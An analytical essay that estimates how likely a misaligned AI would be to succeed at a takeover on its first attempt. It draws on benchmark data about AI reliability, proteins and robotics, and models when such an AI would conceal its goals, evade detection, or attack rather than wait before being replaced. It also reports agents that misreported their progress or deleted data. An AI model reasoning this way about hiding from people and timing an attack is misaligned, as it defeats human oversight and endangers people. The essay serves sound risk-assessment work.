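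Finally, an AI can skip a test by building something that works whichever theory is true. When engineers built the first GPS satellites, they allowed for running the clocks with or without Einstein's correction, which is about 38 microseconds a day at that height. That design had to cover only one uncertainty with two possible answers. With five uncertainties and ten plausible answers to each, a design would have to work in 100,000 cases, and it could still fail if the true answer to any of them was one nobody had thought of.

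An AI that used all of these methods well would need far fewer experiments than a human laboratory. *If Anyone Builds It* claims only that the need for data would slow an AI much less than people expect. That claim is plausible for technologies close to existing ones, but less so for a machine unlike anything anyone has measured.

### Chaos and the cost of computing

Some events stay unpredictable even to someone who knows the rules perfectly. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. An error of size ε at the start becomes about ε × e^(λt) after a time t, where λ measures how quickly errors grow. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size D, it lasts for a time of

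(1/λ) × ln(D/ε)

Measuring ten times as accurately makes ε ten times smaller, which adds only ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to the length of the forecast. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Instruments ten times as accurate would then extend the forecast by about six and a half days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate by about 20 days.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue from this that some abilities have a low ceiling. Detailed weather simulations that look more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than guesses based on past records for the same place. Better instruments can extend this limit a little, but quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify it until it matters. Heninger and Johnson suspect that parts of human behaviour are unpredictable for the same reason,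 which would make people harder to manipulate, but they say it is still partly an open question how chaotic the brain as a whole is.

Commenters on the essay pointed out that an agent can be dangerous without forecasting perfectly. Human swindlers manipulate people without being able to predict their every thought. Good planners avoid plans that depend on next month's weather, just as good pinball players keep the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the table. One commenter imagined an AI equal to 10 trillion very capable people, each working at 100 times normal speed, which would be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient. Heninger and Johnson also say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room to improve on human ability, so chaos rules out a perfect planner but not one vastly better than humans.

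Chaos also disrupts a plan much less if someone can correct it along the way. If errors double every two days, they grow by only about 40% between daily checks. But an AI would need sensors to get this feedback and a way to act on it, and people might find these or cut the connection. If the AI released something into the atmosphere that it could not control afterwards, it would have to rely on averages, which are often predictable even when the details are not.

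Computing power sets a different limit. Even when scientists know all the rules of a system, there may be no quicker way to find out what it will do than to apply the rules step by step. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. In Ruthenis's terms, E and G may determine the right action, but calculating it could take longer than trying it.

The exact simulations of atoms that Sokolsky ruled out are an extreme case. A full description of 300 particles, each with two possible states, takes up to 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But this limit applies to general methods and exact answers. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead without working through every day in between, and an AI with good judgement would look for inventions that allow similar shortcuts.

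### An AI that knows nothing after 1911

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Hassabis would count success as a sign of AGI.

*The Einstein Test*, an earlier proposal by Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), has more precise rules. Historians of science would write questions that contained no hint of the answer, and the AI could give up or ask for the results of any affordable experiment that was possible at the time. Providing these results is fairer to the AI, since Einstein's contemporaries could do experiments too, but an AI that passed would not have shown that it could find the answer without them.

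The 1911 cut-off also gives the model quite a lot of help. By then Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy argues that a language model cannot make such a leap from experience to a new basic assumption, but could plausibly derive the consequences. If so, a model that had read everything up to 1911 would already have part of the hardest work done for it. It would still have to realise that it needed the mathematics of curved space, which Einstein saw only in 1912.

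Researchers have started to build such historical models, and so far the results are poor. Zhang Jiaxin, summarising a report in *Nature* for a Chinese newspaper, describes Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum theory, along with Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. One of its answers, that light breaks up into many separate pulses, was close to the right idea, but it mostly failed and produced plausible phrases in the style of old physics books.

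The largest model of this kind in April 2026 was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It cannot be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was well known by 1930, but it shows how hard the test is to set up. The filters missed some later text, so the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Scanning errors in the old books also reduce performance. In controlled experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Given examples of computer programs, the team's historical models could write new ones, but only single lines or small changes to the examples.

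These failures are weak evidence of what the best AI systems of 2026 can infer. A model whose training text never mentions general relativity has also had far less text to learn from, while the strongest models have been trained on thousands of accounts of it. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, but a cut-off of 1911 would leave them with less text.

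A more controlled experiment avoids the problem of old text. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of imaginary planets that all obeyed Newton's law. Zhang reports that the model learned something useful about the orbits but never found the law. Instead, it produced a different law of gravity for each planetary system, and every one was wrong. A system like that would be an unreliable guide to new situations, including the one it would face at a first attempt. But this model was trained specifically to predict orbits, and a general reasoning system might look for one law that covered them all.

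General systems have produced new ideas in mathematics. In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. It drew heavily on ideas already in the literature, but Mullainathan regards the result as a real conceptual advance because the AI also introduced new abstractions instead of just searching through cases. The result counts against any claim that AI can only repeat what it has read. However, mathematics suits Ruthenis's argument unusually well, because the AI could check every step of its reasoning without measuring anything.

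## What AI systems get right at the first attempt

An AI can check a proof without feedback from the outside world, so mathematics is where it should do best without practice. Software is harder to judge, because running a program shows whether it works but not whether anyone needs it. New proteins and robots have to work outside the computer, where one wrong assumption about nature can ruin an otherwise good design.

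### Mathematics

In February 2026 OpenAI tried its models on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, so that no model could have read the answers. After hearing from experts, the company judged that at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026). It had also expected its proof of the second problem to be correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and other people's analysis. OpenAI's staff interacted with the models during the work, so the attempts weren't entirely unaided. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best system got six or seven of a second set of ten problems basically right.

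A much larger test followed in October. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 research problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and the model solved or made progress on 372 of them (about 9%), as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The share it solved completely must be lower.

According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. People had to check the others by reading them carefully. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

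### What one visible attempt can hide

A single prompt can lead to several attempts, because models of this kind reason privately at length before they answer. They can try an idea, run into a contradiction, drop the idea and start again, and the reader sees only the final version.

The cost of finding a proof gives a rough idea of how much discarded work lies behind it. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten new results in mathematics and computer science, each with a Lean proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 per result. Assuming a round price of $10 per million tokens, $200 would buy 20 million tokens, about as much text as 150 novels. A finished proof is far shorter, so almost all of that text would be work that readers of the proof never see.

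Private trials help a great deal if the system can tell which of them succeeded. Suppose each trial has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof, and a perfect checker rejects all the incorrect ones. After about 300 trials, the system has a 95% chance of holding a correct proof, which it can present as its first attempt. Without a checker, it would pick one of the 300 at random and be right 1% of the time.

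A proof checker that rarely makes mistakes may still be too unreliable. If it accepts every correct proof and one bad proof in a hundred, about half of the proofs it accepts will be wrong, because bad proofs are about a hundred times as common as correct ones. OpenAI's mistake about the second First Proof problem was of this type.

A system that succeeds at its first visible attempt may have already gone through trial and error in private, where failures had few consequences. This would help an AI with a secret plan, but only with the parts it can test in private.

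### Software and research tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of software tasks. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon in the same way. Both horizons measure task difficulty by the time a person would need, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

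If h is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success at a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon then comes to h/4^(1/b). It is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and only a sixteenth if b is a half. A system that completes half of all 12-hour tasks might therefore be 80% reliable only on tasks of 45 minutes.

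The 50% horizon has grown very quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

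Human completion time is also an unreliable unit for measuring AI ability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate barely changed in any version of that analysis. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes and those taking 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

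For the newest systems, the available 80% figures differ by a factor of more than 100. An extrapolation of METR's results, based on a general index of AI ability, gives the best systems of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares this with what OpenAI and Google have published about real work inside the two companies, and finds it 133 times too long for OpenAI and 177 times too long for Google. This implies 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

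Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam answers in an addendum. Researchers give agents whatever they are working on, including ideas that turn out to be hopeless, whereas people have completed most of METR's tasks. If a tenth of the real tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at about 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. But METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. They have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

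In OpenAI's own data, agents' success depends heavily on the type of work. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing code for running finished models. The 46% was double the 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI measured these rates itself and has some interest in showing fast progress.

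The agent gets plenty of feedback during all of these attempts. It writes some code, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the mistake. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging in which each repair reveals a new problem. These still count as first attempts, even though the agent can correct itself as it works.

AI systems do worse when the computer can't supply the feedback. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

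The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI ability.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The same AI can look excellent if it needs only one success and can discard its failures, as an inventor can, but hopeless if every attempt has to succeed, as every step must for a tightrope walker.

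If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance of succeeding in all k is p^k. With OpenAI's October figures and five tries, this gives:

| Type of task | One try | At least once in five | All five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking on a training run | 79% | 99.96% | 31% |
| Research task of two to four hours | 46% | 95% | 2% |
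| Writing code for running finished models | 25% | 76% | 0.1% |

A model's attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, where the model succeeds about half the time. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a coin toss, it would succeed in all six on only one task in 64.

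This makes retrying less useful than the table suggests, since the system fails some tasks every time, but it also makes the system more dependable than the table suggests on the tasks it can do. An AI that knew which tasks it always gets right could build a plan entirely from them, although it might be hard to learn this without trying the tasks.

METR doesn't report a horizon at 99% success. Measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The existing tests therefore provide the least evidence about the very high reliability that a long plan needs if there is only one chance to carry it out.

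### Proteins

Many drugs work by binding (sticking) to a particular molecule in the body, and designing a small protein that binds to a chosen target is a standard test for AI in biology. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the 3D structures of five target proteins. The model designed shapes to fit them using reasoning and ordinary computer code, and specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 of the designs in its laboratory, and that 35 (10.9%) bound to the intended target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets.

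These 322 designs had already passed a private round of selection, so the computer's check let through about eight bad designs for every good one. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19% success rate in the paper that introduced it.

If 11% of designs work, the chance that n designs all fail is 0.89^n. That drops below 5% when n reaches

ln(0.05) / ln(0.89) ≈ 25.7

so a designer needs 26 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. At RFdiffusion's rate, 15 would be enough. A laboratory can test 26 designs side by side, so this needs neither 26 rounds of work nor any learning from the failures. It does need one round of testing, because without it the designer has 26 proteins and no idea which of them work.

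The calculation assumes that every design has the same chance of success and that failures are independent, but the results for individual targets contradict this. The five targets had 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successes, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). If OpenAI divided the 322 designs about equally, roughly 64 went to each target, and the success rate ranged from 28% for the easiest to 1.6% for the hardest. A designer would then need 10 designs for the easiest target and about 190 for the hardest, and wouldn't know in advance how hard a new target would be.

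OpenAI also tested GPT-6 models on antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders. The models redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound their targets. In a similar test on five antibodies already used as treatments, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments (66%) still bound. At a 70% success rate, three designs give a 97% chance of at least one success. The models did so much better here because they started with antibodies that already worked. Lockheed's engineers had the same advantage over the Wright brothers, since they were improving on existing aircraft.

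A useful protein also has to do more than bind. As oaoage points out, later tests have to show whether it ignores other molecules, stays stable, has the desired effect in living cells and is safe. Fewer than 11% of designs would meet all of these requirements, but the binding results alone aren't enough to work out how many fewer.

### Robots trained in simulation

Robots give a more direct test of whether practice inside a computer can replace practice in the world. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a neural network that OpenAI trained entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. An ordinary program chose the turns, and the network had to move the fingers without dropping the cube. With no further training, the real hand finished six of ten attempts from easier starting positions and two of ten from the hardest ones.

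The engineers knew that their simulator was wrong in many small ways, so they kept varying it. The network was trained with cubes of different sizes and weights and with different amounts of friction, so that the real hand would be just one more variation. As with the GPS clocks, this protects only against errors that the engineers thought of.

A little real-world data can correct a simulator's errors. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues trained a racing drone in simulation and used a small amount of data from real flights to correct the simulator. The drone then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It crashed in some of the races it lost, a kind of failure that is tolerable in a sport but not in a secret operation.

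### Where practice is still needed

The success rates don't fall steadily from mathematics to the physical world. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of its mathematics problems, while 11% of its new proteins and 70% of its redesigned antibody loops bound. These rates can't be meaningfully compared because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

Tasks differ in how people discover a failure and what resources it uses. OpenAI's model failed to solve more than 3,600 mathematics problems, and those failures used only computing time. A laboratory had to test the proteins to find that 35 bound and 287 didn't. When a robot hand drops a cube, anyone in the room can see it. In 2026, AI systems can do without real-world practice to the extent that a computer can check whether they have succeeded, and the computer check for proteins is still poor.

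A plan to overthrow humanity would combine all of these kinds of task. An AI could test software privately, and could probably get a few dozen proteins tested under an innocent pretext. It would find it much harder to check how governments, soldiers and frightened crowds would react. METR's open-ended tasks are the nearest thing to evidence here, because they also depend on judgement and have no automatic check, and AI systems did badly on them. But those tasks are very different from a military crisis, and none of the tasks in this section had an opponent trying to make the AI fail.

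Later systems may exceed these rates. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on research tasks in seven months. A model that understood proteins better might reject most of the bad designs before anyone made them, which would move protein design closer to mathematics without any new laboratory work. Companies have made their fastest progress in mathematics and coding, largely because a computer can mark millions of practice answers during training. Nobody yet knows how far the resulting skill carries over to work that a computer can't mark.

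## The odds of a long plan that cannot be repeated

An AI could be good at every step of a plan against humanity and still be unlikely to complete the plan. If a plan has n necessary steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the plan succeeds with probability p^n. A plan with twenty steps, each with a 95% chance of success, has a 0.95^20, or 36%, chance of succeeding. To have a 95% chance overall, the AI would need about a 99.7% chance of success at each step.

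This formula applies to a planner who writes out all twenty instructions in advance and never revises them. Most planners watch what happens and adjust. Someone organising a surprise party cannot rehearse it with the guest of honour, but if the bakery closes early they can buy a cake somewhere else.

Suppose the planner notices every failed step and can retry 80% of them, once each, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

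0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and the plan with probability 0.988^20, or 79%. A planner can correct a plan while it runs even if nobody has run it before, and in this example the corrections more than double its chances.

Making more of the failures repairable would help more than allowing more retries for each one. If the planner could retry the same 80% of failures as often as necessary, the plan would still succeed only 82% of the time, because one step in a hundred would fail beyond repair. If the planner could retry every failure just once, the plan would succeed 95% of the time.

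A planner can also have more than one way of doing something. If two independent methods each work 80% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 96%. The number of steps that must succeed may therefore be much smaller than the number of steps the AI takes.

### What takes the second chance away

Once people discover a secret plan, carrying out its other steps better won't make it secret again. The chance that every step goes unnoticed is also p^n, where p is the chance that one step goes unnoticed and n is the number of steps. If people have a 2% chance of noticing each step, a twenty-step plan stays secret only 67% of the time. Retrying a failed step can make the plan more likely to work, but it also gives people another chance to notice.

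Some steps also cannot be undone. A host can rewrite an email draft, but not a letter that has already arrived. If the planner could retry only 40% of failed steps instead of 80%, the plan's chance of success would drop from 79% to 53%.

Retrying helps with bad luck, but not with a mistake that the planner will repeat. For example, a host who has the wrong date will give it to the caterer on the second call too. If such mistakes meant that retries succeeded only half the time, the plan would succeed 54% of the time.

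Common causes can also help the planner. If all twenty steps depend on one assumption that has a 95% chance of being true, and all of them work if it is true, the plan has a 95% chance of success, compared with 36% if each step had an independent 95% chance. An AI with a very good general understanding of the world could therefore do much better than the simple formula suggests. But if it were wrong about something basic, such as how people behave in an emergency, many steps could fail at once and retries would be useless.

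The last difficulty is that opponents adapt. Suppose the fifth step fails and the planner repairs it, but the failure alerts the defenders. If each of the remaining 15 steps now has an 85% chance of success instead of 95%, the chance that all of them succeed falls from 46% to 9%. Nobody knows the real figures for a plan against humanity, but an early failure could reduce the plan's chances far more by alerting defenders than by spoiling one step.

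### How well AI agents correct themselves

The 79% also depends on the planner noticing its failures, and AI agents often miss theirs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. After making a first mistake, the agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never noticed the mistake, and when nothing visibly broke, they caught it about one time in seven.

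Agents' recovery from mistakes depended heavily on feedback. In software engineering, they overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still completed the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. In general computer use, they usually noticed that something was wrong but completed the task only 19% of the time, because they had no equally good way to check a repair.

The mistakes also came in clusters, so the steps were far from independent. In software work, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% wrong after a mistake, which made retrying after a failure much less reliable. Some mistakes were also permanent. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, losing weeks of computation, and the benchmark still scored the run as a success.

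Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI to examine 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the agents had received evidence of their error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Restarting from an earlier point would often not have helped, because in 56 runs the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

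Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Since the study includes only failures, it can't show how often agents correct themselves.

An agent that keeps trying can succeed despite many mistakes if those mistakes are harmless. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated world where agents have to survive, most agents eventually overcame errors that the simulation reported. One got seven commands to succeed after 468 rejections. Agents did worse at long preparations that produced no error messages. A secret plan would require a lot of such preparation, and 468 visible failures would end it.

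An AI capable of threatening humanity would presumably be much better at catching its own mistakes than these agents. But it would still need a way to find out that a step had failed, and it would get no error message if people became suspicious and hid it.

### A half-life for AI agents

A simpler approach is to ignore the individual steps and measure how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The success rate already includes the effect of any corrections the agent makes along the way. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, took this approach in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

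Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, with a constant chance of decaying in each minute however long they have lasted. If h is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

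This is the p^n formula again, with minutes in place of steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the half-life is about 13.5 steps, and a 20-step plan succeeds with probability 2^(−20/13.5), the same 36% as before. At 99% per step the half-life is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. An agent that fails a tenth as often can therefore carry out a plan ten times as long with the same chance of success.

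The formula also gives the longest task that the agent can do with 99% reliability. Setting S(t) to 0.99 gives

t = h × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.0145h ≈ h/69

An agent that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would thus be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes, and 99.9% reliable on tasks of about one minute. Its 50% horizon is about 69 times its 99% horizon, a difference of about six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as METR estimated in 2025, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, the gap is two years.

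### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord found that this curve matched METR's 2025 results about as well as METR's own, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. There were already signs that it was too simple. If the failure rate were constant, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it to be only a quarter to a sixth. Human results didn't fit either. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so at a constant failure rate they would have completed 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

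*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) later gave the idea more support. It covers 10,664 runs on tasks of varying lengths, and a constant chance of failure per step best described the results in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the pattern was closer to a sudden drop, with strong models nearly perfect up to a certain length and much worse beyond it. On such tasks, the half-life formula would badly underestimate an AI's chance of success if its plan was just under that length.

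By then Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted another researcher's analysis of METR's data, which used a more flexible curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original half-life model. If k is less than 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the beginning is less likely to fail later. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For two agents with the same 50% horizon, this makes a large difference at both ends:

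| Length of task compared with the 50% horizon | Success if the failure rate is constant | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99.3% | 96% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% |

The new curve gives an AI a better chance of completing a very long plan, but it lowers the length of task the AI can complete with near certainty. With k at 0.6, the agent with the 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 37 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better, though, and its 99% horizon is about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain".

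It isn't even clear that the failure rate falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks, the hard ones, and 16 hours on the rest. It completes 73% of one-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks, and nearly all the eight-hour tasks it completes are easy ones. If the failure rate were the same for every task, completing 73% at one hour would imply completing only 8% at eight hours. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant for each task.

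Running the agent on the same tasks more than once helps separate the two explanations. If every task has a constant failure rate, and long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, the agent is as likely, on average, to complete a one-hour task twice in two tries as to complete a two-hour task once. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's repeated runs and found no convincing evidence for any model that the failure rate falls within a task.

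For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if mistakes accumulated. The newer data were less consistent, and when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. These results also depend on assumptions that can't be tested with these data. One is that the minutes a person needs are a fair measure of how much work an AI has to do. This is doubtful because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A better test would use the same task at several lengths.

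More data of the same kind would not settle whether an agent is very highly reliable either. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. If 2% of those tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

The half-life model therefore can't estimate the odds of a takeover, which would in any case be very different from METR's software tasks. But it does give a good reason not to treat a 50% horizon as the length of plan an AI can complete reliably. The curves that fit METR's data imply that the reliable length is at least dozens of times shorter, and possibly more than a thousand times shorter, depending on the curve.

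### When an AI would act

An AI with a poor chance today might have a good one later, so it also has to decide when to try. AISafety.info, an introductory website, suggests that a weak AI might just obey people, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and a far more capable one might try to seize control. An AI between the weakest and strongest of these has to choose between acting now and waiting.

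Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 90% chance in a few years. It may not get those years. People could discover its goals, its company could replace it, or another AI with different goals could gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to overpower humanity, first. Let s be the chance that none of this happens. If the AI cares only about success, waiting is better when

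s × 90% > 10%

that is, when s is more than about 11%. An AI that had only a 5% chance of lasting that long would do better to attack now.

This changes if the AI would still achieve something after being replaced, perhaps because its successor had similar goals or because people kept a promise to it. Suppose this benefit is worth a tenth as much to the AI as a successful takeover. If the AI has a 5% chance of lasting, waiting is worth 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14% of a success, compared with 10% for attacking. A failed attack would probably forfeit the benefit, so the AI would lose more by getting caught than it would without that benefit.

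The same reasoning applies to how long an AI would wait. Let q be the chance each year that somebody catches, replaces or overtakes it. If it would gain nothing in that case, waiting another year is worthwhile only if its chance of success grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − q). When q is 50%, its chance must more than double, which is impossible once it has reached 50%. Waiting a year to get from 90% to 99% is worthwhile only if q is below about 9%. An AI would therefore have reason to wait for near certainty only if it were fairly unlikely to be caught, replaced or overtaken in the meantime.

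Defenders can also affect whether and when an AI attacks. If people are improving their security faster than the AI is improving its abilities, its chance of success is falling, and it would do best to attack immediately or not at all. That might lead it to attack earlier than it otherwise would, while it is weaker and more likely to fail, although even a failed attempt could do terrible harm.

### Early failures or a patient AI

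People have some reason to expect warnings. AI companies often replace their best models within months. If each generation had different goals, a misaligned model might attempt a plan with a 10% chance of success because it might never get a better opportunity. Nine in ten such attempts would fail, and many of the failures would be easy to notice.

Staying hidden is also difficult. For people to get no warning, every misaligned model would have to conceal its goals the whole time it was in use, even though it was not yet perfectly reliable at anything else. If each generation had an 80% chance of doing so, five in a row would succeed only 33% of the time.

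The opposing argument is that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough not to waste its one chance. On this view, systems that make hopeless attempts reveal little about systems that would wait until they could succeed. MIRI expects a misaligned AI to show no sign of its real goals until it is nearly certain to win. Training could encourage this patience, because developers correct systems that misbehave openly and keep those that don't, whether they are aligned or only waiting.

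Whether an AI would act early or wait depends largely on whether its successors would share its goals. If they did, it would lose little by being replaced and have little reason to act early, since a successor could carry out the plan with a better chance of success. If their goals differed, the AI would be competing with its successors as well as with people, and waiting would be much riskier. Developers often build new models with similar methods and data, which might give them similar goals, but nobody can currently verify a model's goals well enough to confirm this.

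A patient AI also has to estimate its own chances without a full run of its plan. Suppose 100 different AI systems each have a 5% chance of success, but a few wrongly put it at 60% and attack. Those attempts would still fail 95% of the time. The first attempt would tend to come from a system that badly overrated itself, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Such misjudgments offer less protection when the systems are copies of one model, because the copies would probably all make the same estimate.

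Today's AI systems are bad at judging long plans. When Rahman and colleagues showed six leading models the records of failed runs, even the best model identified the first mistake less than a third of the time. An AI that can't tell where a finished plan went wrong will struggle to predict whether a new one will work. But Rahman and colleagues then trained a far smaller model to find such mistakes, and it did better than the large ones, so this weakness may not last.

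## How safety engineering learns from failure

If a misaligned AI attacked too early and lost, its builders could learn from the failure. How much they learned would depend on the feedback they got, and engineers of dangerous machines have long experience of learning from feedback. Feedback works at very different speeds. An autopilot corrects an aircraft many times a second. An airline can change a procedure within weeks of a near miss, an event that could have become an accident but did not. Manufacturers may need years to change their designs after a crash.

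### Correcting a machine while it runs

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. The controller may be a thermostat, a computer or a person. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) lists four things a controller needs: a goal, a way to affect the system, a model of how the system behaves, and a way to find out what the system is doing. A driver wants to stay in the lane, has a steering wheel, knows which way the car goes when the wheel turns, and can see the road. In thick fog, the driver can no longer see the lines and may crash even though nothing in the car is broken.

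Many accidents happen because the controller's model no longer matches reality, as Leveson (2019) explains in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*. If an autopilot registers a climb while the aircraft is descending, its corrections will make things worse. In one of Leveson's examples, a Navy pilot helping to transport missiles carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. No part had broken and the pilot had followed instructions, so more reliable parts would not have helped.

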